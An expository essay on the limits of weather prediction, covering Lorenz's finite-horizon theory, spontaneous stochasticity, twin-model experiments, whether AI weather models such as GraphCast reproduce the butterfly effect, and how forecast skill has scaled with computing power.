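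Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, describe aircraft measurements of the atmosphere that fit both spectra, k^(−3) for large weather systems and k^(−5/3) below about 500 to 1,000 kilometres. On this theory, each refinement of the observations should extend a weather forecast by roughly the same amount until they reach those scales, and by less and less after that.

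### The real butterfly effect

In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) gave that name to Lorenz's 1969 proposal to distinguish it from ordinary sensitive dependence. They left open whether the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations for a viscous fluid, have a finite horizon in the strict sense. Their evidence from simulations and operational weather forecasts supports the weaker claim that the effect holds for disturbances much smaller than the weather systems of interest but much larger than the eddies that viscosity smooths away. They also found that the effect is intermittent and that ensemble forecasts can give warning of it.

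Viscosity makes this qualification necessary. Bandak and colleagues' figures imply that, in the air near the ground, viscosity starts to dominate at eddies about half a millimetre across, which move at three centimetres per second and turn over in a fiftieth of a second. Because no smaller eddies turn over faster, errors below three centimetres per second grow exponentially at a rate set by these eddies, and the logarithmic formula applies again. Strictly speaking, better measurements can therefore extend the prediction horizon of a viscous fluid without limit, as long as its flow stays smooth.

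By this formula, however, each further decimal digit of precision extends the forecast by only about a twentieth of a second. Extending it by five minutes, the time the largest eddies take to turn over once, would require about 6,500 more digits. Heat rules this out because, as Valadão and colleagues point out, the random motion of molecules constantly disturbs the flow, so the forecaster is in effect using slightly wrong equations. For air near the ground, this thermal disturbance is only about 10,000 times (four digits) smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies, and it grows to match that speed in roughly a fifth of a second. The error can then spread to larger and larger eddies, as Lorenz described.

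### One starting point, many futures

Physicists call the extreme form of this effect spontaneous stochasticity. It is easiest to see in a pair of particles drifting in a turbulent fluid. In 1926 Lewis Fry Richardson found from balloon data that the square of the distance between two balloons grows as the cube of the time. Kolmogorov's law accounts for this, since two particles a distance r apart separate at a speed of about (εr)^(1/3). In units that make ε equal to 1, the equation is

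dr/dt = r^(1/3)

Suppose the particles start at exactly the same point, so r = 0. The equation allows them to stay together forever, to part at once with r = (2t/3)^(3/2), or to stay together for an hour and then part. Even an exact starting point therefore does not determine what happens next, although the equation contains no randomness. Under the exponential law of ordinary chaos, dr/dt = Lr, particles that start together must stay together.

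Because of the cube root, the proportional growth rate, r^(1/3)/r, rises without limit as r shrinks, so in effect the Lyapunov exponent is infinite. In a real fluid, viscosity smooths the flow at very small distances and restores a single solution. Spontaneous stochasticity concerns what happens as a flow becomes more turbulent while the noise in it becomes weaker. If the noise fades slowly enough, it is always strong enough to push the flow towards one solution or another, so the outcome stays random however faint the noise gets.

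The Reynolds number, Re, measures how turbulent a flow is. It is the speed of the largest eddies times their size, divided by the viscosity. Bandak and colleagues estimate that the outcome becomes certain only if the noise fades faster than about e^(−√Re) as Re grows. For the air near the ground, Re is about 2.3 × 10⁸, so the threshold is a number with some 6,500 zeros after the decimal point, and thermal noise is far above it.

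Bandak and colleagues tested whether thermal noise alone could make the largest eddies unpredictable. Direct simulations of a fluid with thermal noise reach Reynolds numbers of only about 500, so the team used a simplified model called the Sabra shell model. It represents all the eddies of a given size by a single complex number. Each number stands for eddies half the size of those before it and is coupled only to its near neighbours. The team added thermal noise to match air at 300 kelvin, then ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, so that the runs differed only in their noise.

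As the Reynolds number rose, the spread between the runs settled on a fixed distribution, when it should have shrunk if the flow were becoming deterministic. Two different forms of noise gave the same distribution. The variation between runs was 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than thermal noise could have caused directly at the eddy size examined. The noise first disturbed the smallest eddies, and the disturbance then spread as a wave to larger and larger ones. Eddies larger than about ten centimetres became random after 3.4 of their own turnover times, not far from the 2.7 of the simple series. That is two seconds for a ten-centimetre eddy and about 17 minutes for one a kilometre wide.

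A shell model describes motion at different sizes but not at different places, and Bandak and colleagues say that their result still needs confirmation in real fluid equations. Later work has moved closer to that. Eyink and Goldenfeld describe simulations by Ortiz and colleagues that kept the fluid equations but allowed only a sparse set of wavelengths, and the results were also consistent with an outcome that stays random. Other simulations have found spontaneous stochasticity in realistic equations for two common instabilities, which occur when layers of fluid slide past each other and when a heavy fluid lies on top of a light one. Both simulations started from an infinitely sharp boundary between the layers, which no real fluid has.

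Laboratory evidence is weaker. Experiments reach much higher Reynolds numbers than simulations, but researchers struggle to track enough initially close particles for long enough. Eyink and Goldenfeld call the results so far inconclusive, although they count the well-established way turbulence mixes dissolved substances as indirect support.

### What mathematicians have proved

The series of turnover times is an argument from units and plausible steps, and nobody has proved its conclusion for the Navier-Stokes equations. Mathematicians have proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, have more than one solution for some rough starting states. The outcome can stay random as the Reynolds number grows only if there are multiple solutions of this kind. Mathematicians have also proved that spontaneous stochasticity occurs in several simplified models, including one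 of particles carried by an artificial random flow.

In 2024 Palmer connected the missing proof to a famous problem, then unsolved, of whether smooth solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations always exist and stay unique. That problem has since been solved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof, found by a system of AI agents, that a fluid initially at rest and driven by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a paper arguing that this can happen without an outside force, but *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had not yet released a calculation their argument depends on.

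These results do not establish a finite horizon. OpenAI's solution is a single vortex that spirals inward under a carefully chosen force, whereas Lorenz's claim is about how fast neighbouring states separate in ordinary turbulence. The same system also proved a more relevant companion result, that a smooth flow without viscosity can develop a singularity with no outside force. Bandak and colleagues had to begin with rough flows because a smooth one remains predictable, even in the limit of infinite Reynolds number, until it develops a singularity. The proof shows that some smooth flows do. No one has proved that these flows then have many possible futures, or that typical flows behave this way.

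### Butterflies and larger errors

A real butterfly may be too small to affect distant weather. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replied to Palmer that friction between molecules would damp the flap of a wing before it could cause a distant tornado. Valadão and colleagues tested this in their shell model by disturbing only eddies below the size at which viscosity dominates. The disturbance shrank at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, for about eight turnover times of the smallest eddies, or less than a fifth of a second in the air near the ground, and then grew exponentially. They concluded that a butterfly could in theory have its famous effect, but that its flap might first fade until it was indistinguishable from thermal noise. Even if the flap did fade, forecasts could reach no further ahead, because thermal noise sets off the same growth.

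Dale Durran and Mark Gingrich raised a more practical objection in 2014. Durran told Gizmodo that the butterfly effect is real, but he and Gingrich argued that it hardly matters to weather forecasters, because their errors at large scales degrade the forecast first. Using a version of Rotunno and Snyder's model, they found that with a k^(−5/3) spectrum, starting errors of the same absolute size shorten a forecast by about the same amount whatever their scale. An error in the large eddies quickly spreads down to the small ones, which then disturb the large ones.

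The formula T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/ε fits this finding, since it includes the size of the error but not the scale of the eddies it occurs in. In the air near the ground, knowing nothing about the millimetre-sized eddies means an error of about three centimetres per second, which is as large as a 1% error in the speed of the kilometre-wide eddies. A forecaster who could track every eddy down to a millimetre would therefore gain little without also measuring the largest ones to better than 1%.

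Palmer points out that present weather forecasts rely on observations tens of kilometres apart, which leave kilometre-scale motions almost completely unknown. Errors at that scale are already too large to grow much, while errors in the large weather patterns start small and grow at once. The small scales dominate error growth only when the starting errors are far smaller than today's. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that very small starting errors in physics-based weather models grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each further reduction extends the forecast by less.

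Durran and Gingrich's objection therefore doesn't remove Lorenz's limit, since their own model also has one. It does imply that forecasters would gain more from measuring ordinary winds and temperatures more accurately than from building a denser network to catch the smallest eddies, as long as large-scale errors are well above the level where reducing them further adds very little forecast time. How much time better measurements could add depends on how far today's forecasts fall short of the limit.

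## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

People usually put the limit of weather prediction at two weeks, a figure older than the theory they now cite for it. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and several colleagues published a report that drew on the first computer models of the global atmosphere. Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) reviewed that decade's work and found that the models differed in how fast errors grew. The two-week limit came from Mintz and Arakawa's model, in which errors doubled every five days.

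An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The two-week estimate therefore applies when the initial error in a forecaster's picture of today's weather is about a seventh of the difference between today's weather and that of a randomly chosen day. By the formula for ordinary chaos, reducing that initial error tenfold would have added 3.3 doubling times, or more than 16 days. So in 1966 two weeks was a practical limit that depended on the quality of the observations, and better observations should have extended it considerably.

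Later writers usually credit the two-week figure to Lorenz's 1969 work on flows with many scales. According to *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), they connect it with the idea that eddies smaller than 38 metres hardly affect the total prediction time. On that reading, two weeks would be an intrinsic limit that no instrument could extend. But Lorenz's 1969 model was poorly suited to finding the limit, because it left out friction and the process by which large storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* recommends treating two weeks as a hypothesis. Evidence for an intrinsic limit near that figure has to come from newer models.

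### Running the weather twice

Forecasters measure the practical limit by comparing old forecasts with the weather that followed. A common score, the anomaly correlation, measures how closely the forecast departures from normal conditions match the actual ones. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a random guess. By convention, a forecast is useful until the score drops to 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts that point at about ten days for the pressure pattern about five kilometres above the middle latitudes.

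Researchers estimate the intrinsic limit with a computer model because they can't rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different start. They run the model twice from almost identical starting states, treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measure how long the two take to differ as much as two randomly chosen states. Both runs use the same model, so the forecast has no model error and the runs diverge only because their starting states differ.

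Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, simulated the whole globe on a mesh of about four kilometres, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. Errors grew much as they do in turbulence with a k^(−5/3) spectrum, which supports Lorenz's claim of a finite horizon. Judt estimated the global average limit at two to three weeks. In a later analysis of the same simulation, Judt (2019) found a limit of a little over two weeks for the middle latitudes and the polar regions, and more than 20 days for the tropics. Vonich and Hakim (2026), whose results in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* challenge these estimates, summarise the twin experiments of Judt and Tobias Selz as showing that errors level off at 17 days in the middle latitudes.

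### What a tenfold better start would buy

Zhang and colleagues asked how far forecasts could reach beyond ten days, towards the intrinsic limit, if observations improved. They used the forecasting model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with a grid spacing of nine kilometres. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, with starting errors as large as those in real forecasts. They then repeated the runs with starting errors a tenth as large.

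Cutting the errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their present size made the weather predictable for three to five days longer. With present-day errors, the forecasts drifted as far apart as they ever would in 10 to 12 days. With the smaller errors, this took 14 to 15 days. The anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after about 10 days with present-day errors and after 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones.

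One of the better-informed forecasts illustrates how wrong a forecast can be at the limit of predictability. Started on 24 December 2015, it predicted that on 8 January 2016 northern Europe would be slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States would be extremely cold. In fact, most of northern Europe was more than five degrees colder than normal, and most of the United States had ordinary or mild weather.

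Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's starting error by 20% would extend forecasts by one day and halving it would extend them by two. If errors grew at a constant exponential rate, so that every halving gained two days, a tenfold cut would gain 6.6 days, and each further tenfold cut another 6.6. But errors cut tenfold took only three or four days to grow back to today's size, doubling about once a day. Small errors therefore grew faster than large ones, as Lorenz's theory requires.

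Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with an equation that goes back to Lorenz:

dE/dt = (aE + b)(1 − E)

E is the squared error as a fraction of its final level. The factor 1 − E makes the error level off as E approaches 1. The term aE produces exponential growth, and the constant b makes the error grow even when E is zero. While E is very small, the equation reduces to dE/dt = b, so the squared error grows from zero at a constant rate. This is the law derived earlier for turbulence.

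The constant b works like a starting error that nobody can remove. While the error is small, cutting it from E₀ to E₁ extends the forecast by roughly

(1/a) ln((E₀ + b/a)/(E₁ + b/a))

Once E₁ is well below b/a, reducing it further barely extends the forecast. Zhang and colleagues ran the fitted equation with E starting at 10⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth of the initial error in their better-informed forecasts. The resulting curve is almost identical to the previous one, with a gain of perhaps hours or minutes, compared with about 20 days if each halving of the error added two days.

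Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, disputed the study, partly because earlier researchers had used the constant b to represent flaws in a forecasting model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that their forecasts all came from the same model, so model error could not have made them diverge. They conceded that better observations alone would not provide the extra five days, because the experiment also assumes a nearly perfect model.

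The evidence is also limited because it covers only six start dates in two short periods. The team had the resources for only one pair of runs with a finer American model, on a three-kilometre grid, though that pair agreed with the ECMWF results. Sun and colleagues also accept that the estimate could change once grid spacing falls below about a kilometre and models fully resolve thunderstorms. Zhang and colleagues thought their estimate was more likely too long than too short, because finer models will probably contain more small, fast-growing disturbances.

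The horizon also depends on the size of the weather feature. In the runs with reduced errors, features smaller than 200 kilometres became unpredictable within three days, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres within ten. Some quantities are even harder to predict. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives a predictability range of one to two days for rainfall at the scale of individual storm systems, and one to three days for the intensity of a tropical cyclone that has already reached its peak.

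### Clouds as the source of fast growth

Thunderstorms appear to supply the constant push in Zhang and colleagues' equation. When water vapour condenses in rising air, it releases heat, which makes the air rise faster, so a slight difference in temperature or humidity can determine where a storm forms. In the ECMWF runs, the forecasts first differed where it was raining. The differences then travelled with the larger weather systems and after three days had reached all parts of the middle latitudes.

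Sun and Zhang had tested this earlier in *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* by removing the moisture from a simulated atmosphere. In the dry simulation, every reduction in starting error lengthened the forecast, without limit. With moisture and strong storms, small errors grew rapidly and spread to larger scales. Sun and colleagues reported that random noise added to the dry model shrank for the first 36 hours.

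Today's forecasts have not yet reached this limit. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, simulated 12 cases and reduced the starting error in stages from its present size to a thousandth of that. Perfecting the starting conditions extended the forecast range by four to five days, and a 90% cut in the error achieved nearly all of that gain. They found that heat released in clouds sets the intrinsic limit. At present error levels, however, it matters little on average, and errors grow mainly in the large weather patterns. Their result agrees with Durran and Gingrich's argument that butterflies have little practical importance for forecasting.

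Many models are too coarse to contain individual storms, so they calculate only the average effect of many clouds. In the same work, Selz and colleagues found that such a scheme lengthened the apparent horizon by 5 to 10%, but only when the starting error was small. According to a project report on this research for ECMWF, the scheme slows the early growth of errors because it cannot reproduce how quickly two nearly identical cloud fields become different. A simulation that leaves out small, fast processes therefore makes the atmosphere look more predictable than a detailed simulation does.

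### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim obtained skilful forecasts of real weather well beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere in six-hour steps. The version they used divides the globe into boxes one degree across, about 110 kilometres at the equator. They took both the starting states and the record of what happened next from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model.

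Vonich and Hakim took 732 start times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020, and for each one looked for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a program can calculate how a small change to any number in the starting state would affect the forecast's error. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. They fitted two days of weather first, then lengthened the period by three days at a time, up to 14.

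Ten days ahead, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts started from the unaltered ERA5 states, so the typical error was about 63% lower. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%.

For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim extended the fit to 32 days. These forecasts were as accurate on day 15 as the ordinary ones were on day 5. Their anomaly correlation stayed above the conventional threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill remained statistically detectable until day 33. Increased smoothness alone did not explain these scores. A smaller test with a different reconstruction of past weather gave similar results.

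Vonich and Hakim argue that if fast error growth at small scales limited forecasts to about two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that, but they found 61 that do. They think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere is at least this predictable at large scales and that its small scales disturb the large ones only weakly.

However, the method uses information from the future, which weakens the inference more than it may seem. The doubling map shows why. Suppose that at every step a random nudge moves x by up to a thousandth. Nobody can foresee the nudges, so even a forecaster who knows the starting value exactly loses track after about ten steps. But someone who has seen the whole sequence can find a new starting value from which the undisturbed rule stays within a thousandth of the disturbed path, however long the sequence is. A nudge at the first step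 has the same later effect as moving the starting value by half as much, a nudge at the second step has the same effect as moving it by a quarter as much, and so on, so adding all these shifts to the original starting value gives the new one.

No measurement can extend that system's ten-step horizon, but once the later steps are known, it is always possible to find a starting value that works for a hundred steps. That value is slightly wrong, and it works because it contains information about later nudges. In the real atmosphere, unresolved thunderstorms could act like the nudges, and an optimised starting state could compensate in advance for some of them, and also for GraphCast's own errors.

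Such a start is not guaranteed to exist for a model as complicated as GraphCast, but Vonich and Hakim could adjust about ten million numbers for each forecast. That is only 1.6% of the number of values a 32-day forecast had to match, so the starting state could not simply store the answer.

Vonich and Hakim tested for this problem by giving the 732 optimised states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei with a different design. A starting state closer to the real weather should improve any good model's forecasts. At day four, when the benefit was greatest, the squared error fell by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts became worse. They conclude that the adjustments mix real corrections to the starting weather with corrections for GraphCast's errors.

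The comparison puts the optimised states at a slight disadvantage. GraphCast starts from two snapshots six hours apart, but Pangu-Weather starts from only one, so half of the optimised information went unused. Converting the states to Pangu-Weather's finer grid also added errors. On the other hand, both networks were trained on ERA5, so they may share errors that the same adjustment would correct. The 21% shows that some of the benefit carries over to another model, but not how much of it comes from a more accurate picture of the weather.

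On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Independent observations from weather balloons suggest that ERA5 does make this circulation too weak. But adding only the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each start time.

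Those changes also had to be extremely fine. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast twice from slightly different states, the difference eventually doubled about once a day. At that rate an error grows a billionfold in 30 days. This is why the seven-digit arithmetic used for the first 732 fits stopped being worthwhile at 14 days, and the longer fits needed double precision. A weather service would have to find equally fine adjustments without knowing how the weather will turn out, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, by Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, cautiously describes the result as predictability beyond two weeks "within AI models".

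### AI models without butterflies

Another problem is that GraphCast doesn't reproduce the process thought to limit prediction, in which very small errors grow faster than large ones. In 2023, Selz and Craig gave Pangu-Weather starting errors of different sizes and discovered that, unlike in physics-based models, very small errors grew no faster than large ones. They found no sign of a finite horizon. The AI models GraphCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM behaved the same way. Selz concludes that these models "incorrectly suggest infinite predictability".

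The models are still chaotic, but they lack the real butterfly effect. In a second study, published in 2026, Selz and Craig found the same gap in AI models of very different designs, including some that generate many possible forecasts. They suspected that the cause was the data the models are all trained on.

Vonich and Hakim know of this work but interpret it differently. They suggest that if small scales affect large ones only weakly, a model without fast small-scale error growth may be right about the atmosphere rather than defective. Settling the question requires a system whose true error growth is known.

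In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used such a system, another set of equations by Lorenz. Its 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns, and its 256 fast variables represent small-scale processes. The researchers trained 12 neural networks of identical design on the system's output, varying only how much detail the training data contained.

One network was given only the slow variables, once every ten time steps. It forecast them accurately but had no butterfly effect, and its Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the true one. Another network was given every variable at every step. It reproduced the true exponent fairly well and showed rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Judging the system's predictability by error growth in the more accurate network would therefore have given an answer wrong by a factor of about eight.

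Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the less faithful network forecasts better because it learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones, without having to follow the fast variables themselves, whose errors grow rapidly. A coarse network can accurately predict how errors of today's size grow even if it misrepresents the growth of the tiny errors that determine the intrinsic limit.

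Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be almost impossible, because friction and mixing erase differences over time, and a backward calculation has to magnify them again. Physics-based simulations blow up when run backwards. Yet a network trained on ERA5 "predicted" the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future. This means the network has learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

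They looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time, respectively. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, and its small errors grew quickly, starting at the smallest scales and then spreading to larger ones.

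The drop from 9.3 days to 2.0 does not measure the atmosphere's predictability, because the networks add some error of their own each time they are applied. A nine-day forecast takes nine applications of the 24-hour network and 216 of the 1-hour network. Kieu had found that a much simpler network also forecast better when it jumped straight to the target time than when it took many small steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have restored the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and its errors did not always grow fastest where it was raining, the way they do in physics-based models. The experiment with Lorenz's equations is better evidence, because the right answer is known.

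Newer AI models produce a set of possible forecasts and learn to make the spread of those forecasts match the real uncertainty. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (September 2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four of these models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and a version of NeuralGCM that combines a neural network with physical equations. They found that uncertainty moved from small scales to larger ones over five days in all four, as it should, but concluded that even these models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors.

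That conclusion rests on narrow evidence. Chen and colleagues used only one start date, in June 2021, chosen for its strong storms over North America. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the spread in three of the models was already at its maximum at the start, so it could not grow. Only NeuralGCM began with much less spread, which shrank for a few hours and then stayed too low. This may be because its designers filter out small-scale motions to keep the model stable.

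### What the estimates support

The practical limit is about ten days for large patterns in the middle latitudes and much shorter for storms and rain. It is well established because forecasters check it against real weather every day. *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts* (Craig and Selz, 2025) starts from the finding that forecasts of these large patterns have on average not yet reached the intrinsic limit. Judt sees the most room for improvement in the tropics, where finer models that represent storms directly could help.

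Scientists infer the intrinsic limit from simulations. In several physics-based models with different designs, the limit is roughly 14 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Because the models agree, the figure is unlikely to be an accident of one model, but they all simplify clouds, so the real limit could be several days shorter or longer. These figures are for single forecasts of the weather on a particular day. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate of about 23 days for ensemble forecasts, which average out some of the unpredictable detail.

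The slow error growth in AI models is not evidence against these estimates, because a model trained on coarse data would show it whether small scales disturb the real atmosphere strongly or weakly. The physics-based models could also be wrong about how strongly clouds disturb large weather patterns, but they at least include a version of that process.

Vonich and Hakim suggest a better test, which is to run their optimised states in physics-based models. If the benefit lasted for weeks there, it would be hard to attribute to GraphCast's peculiarities. It would be even more convincing if a method found such states from past observations alone and then forecast the weather of a particular day three or four weeks ahead.

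## What more computing power has bought in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the longest-running test of how much computing power improves predictions of a chaotic system. Meteorologists began issuing computer forecasts in the 1950s. Balaji (2020), in *Climbing down Charney's ladder*, recounts how they have used the enormous growth in computing power since then mainly to model smaller boxes of air and more physical processes inside each box. Forecasting centres also use their computers to work out the present state of the atmosphere and to run each forecast many times.

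### Finer grids

A physics-based model divides the air into boxes and calculates the weather in short time steps. Halving the boxes' length, width and height gives eight times as many of them. The time steps must also be half as long, because the calculation becomes unstable if winds or waves can cross more than about one box per step. This doubles the number of steps, so the forecast takes sixteen times as much computation.

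Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give a lower figure, an eightfold increase in computation for each doubling of resolution. That fits a centre that refines its horizontal grid and shortens its time step but keeps the same number of layers. ECMWF's grid boxes shrank from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, a factor of about 23. This multiplied the computation by about 13,000 if each doubling of resolution takes eight times as much, or by about 300,000 if it takes sixteen times as much. Many meteorologists now want one-kilometre boxes with 200 layers, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

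Getting close to a finite forecast horizon therefore takes a great deal of computation. If eddies too small for the grid were a forecaster's only source of error, and they behaved as in Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, halving the grid spacing would cut the gap between the actual forecast and the longest possible one to 63% of its former size. This would take sixteen times the computation. Closing half the gap would take 64 times the computation, and closing half of what remained would multiply it by 64 again.

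### A better picture of the present

A forecast needs a complete starting state, but balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites each measure only a few quantities in some places, with errors. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, in which a computer corrects a recent forecast for the present hour using the new measurements. In November 1997 ECMWF introduced a version that adjusts the starting state until a short forecast from it fits observations made at different times.

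*Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) reports how this and other changes affected forecasts of a standard quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value. Over four years, the typical error in one-day forecasts fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the southern. ECMWF had tested each change in advance, and the improvements in those tests added up to almost exactly the drop that followed, so a run of easily forecast weather cannot explain it.

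The error in the starting state fell well below ten metres, the typical error of a weather balloon. The computer combined many imperfect measurements with the laws of physics to produce a more accurate estimate of the atmosphere than a single balloon could give.

Centres also run ensemble forecasts, which can multiply the computing by 50 to 100. Mass (2026), a meteorologist who writes a weather blog, gives recent figures for the northern hemisphere, counting a forecast as useful while its anomaly correlation stays above the conventional threshold of 0.6. A single run of the main American model is useful for 8 days, the average of the American ensemble for 10, and the European centre's forecasts for 11.

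### What each tenfold increase bought

Thompson and colleagues compared the computing power of NOAA, the American weather agency, with the errors in its temperature forecasts. NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold from 1956 to 2017. The average error in forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree, and this drop was nearly the same for forecasts made three, four, five, six and seven days ahead.

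Based on their fitted lines, each extra day of lead time added about half a degree of error at the computing power of 2017, and removing half a degree takes about thirty times the computing power. Thirtyfold growth therefore made a four-day forecast about as good as a three-day forecast had been. American weather computing power grew by roughly half each year, so this took eight or nine years.

The result agrees with a rule of thumb among forecasters. Bauer (2015) states that forecast skill 3 to 10 days ahead has improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Simmons and Hollingsworth had found the same gain in ECMWF's forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere between 1990 and 2001.

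In *Pushing the complexity barrier*, Gros (2012) estimated how much computing power it takes to halve the error in weather forecasts. Gros used the German weather service's record of the correlation between its forecasts and the actual pressure pattern, and defined the error as 1 minus that correlation. One-day errors halved about every 10 years, and seven-day errors were on course to halve in about 40. Gros assumed that computing power doubled every year and a half, or grew a hundredfold in 10 years and a hundred-million-fold in 40. On these figures, accuracy rises as computing power to the power 0.15 for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 for seven-day forecasts.

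Part of the contrast arises because errors multiply quickly in the first days and level off later, so gaining one day of range removes a much larger share of a one-day error than of a seven-day error. Thompson and colleagues' trend lines imply a similar computing requirement at seven days. They put the error in 2017 at about five degrees and the improvement at 0.3 degrees per tenfold increase in computing power, so halving the error would take about 200 million times the computing power.

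Steeply diminishing returns also occur without chaos. One example is chess, which Omohundro used to illustrate the value of computation. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 Elo rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, enough to score about 80% against the weaker version. Looking further ahead in chess multiplies the number of positions to examine, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing power there too. The diminishing returns in weather forecasting are therefore not in themselves evidence of a predictability horizon.

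### Computers, satellites and methods

Satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same decades as computers, so we can't tell from the trends alone how much each contributed. In Thompson and colleagues' data, differences in computing power statistically account for 73 to 94% of the variation in forecast error. But any other quantity that rose steadily since the 1970s would also have fitted the data well. Gros's estimate is weaker still, because Gros assumed the growth in computing power instead of measuring it, and left out the contributions of data and modelling.

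Thompson and colleagues support their causal interpretation with experiments that forecasters run before buying computers. NOAA can take a calculation that has to finish in one hour, let it run for two, and check whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that more computing power helps, but not that it caused most of the past improvement.

ECMWF separates the causes more directly by keeping an old version of its forecasting system unchanged and running it on new weather, so that only the observations and the weather itself can alter the score. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, 2013) compared this frozen system with the operational one from 2001 to early 2013. For six-day forecasts, the operational system's anomaly correlation rose by about 7.5 percentage points per decade. The frozen system's rose by about 1.5, most likely because of better observations.

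By this test, about a fifth of the progress came from observations alone and about four fifths from ECMWF's changes. Those changes included finer grids, which need bigger computers, but also better physics and assimilation methods, some of which mainly needed research. The test may understate the value of observations, since an old system cannot make full use of new kinds of instrument.

ECMWF's scores stopped rising for about three years from the end of 2009 because the atmosphere had been unusually easy to predict at the start of that period. The same comparison shows this, because the frozen system also scored unusually well in 2009 to 2011. The pause was therefore not evidence that forecasts had reached their limit.

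Satellites mattered more in earlier decades, as forecasts for the southern hemisphere show. In the early 1980s, three-day forecasts for the south were only slightly better than five-day forecasts for the north, because the southern oceans had few weather stations. By 2001 forecasts for the two hemispheres were almost equally good, and those for the south had gained a day of range in only three years. The same model on the same computer forecasts both hemispheres, so computing power alone cannot explain why the south caught up. Simmons and Hollingsworth attribute much of the south's improvement to better satellite data and better ways of assimilating them.

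Mass gives the most credit for improved forecasts to three-dimensional observations of the whole planet. This is compatible with Thorpe's result, because the satellites were already in orbit when his comparison began and assimilating their data takes a great deal of computing. *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) also lists the model, the assimilation and the number of observations as the three main causes. The estimate of about thirtyfold more computing per extra day of range therefore comes from a period when observations and methods improved too. If the satellites and methods had stayed the same, each extra day would have required more computing.

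Simmons and Hollingsworth recall that between 1981 and 1994, ECMWF's forecasts for the first few days improved considerably, but its increasingly realistic model also made small errors grow faster. As a result, forecasts for later days improved less than would be expected from the smaller early errors. During the 1990s, the growth rate changed little from the second day onwards, and more of the early improvement carried over to later days.

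### Training once, forecasting cheaply

Neural networks changed how accuracy depends on computing power, because they do most of their computation during training. Developers train a network such as GraphCast once, and each forecast then often needs only a single graphics processor and runs orders of magnitude faster than a physics-based forecast.

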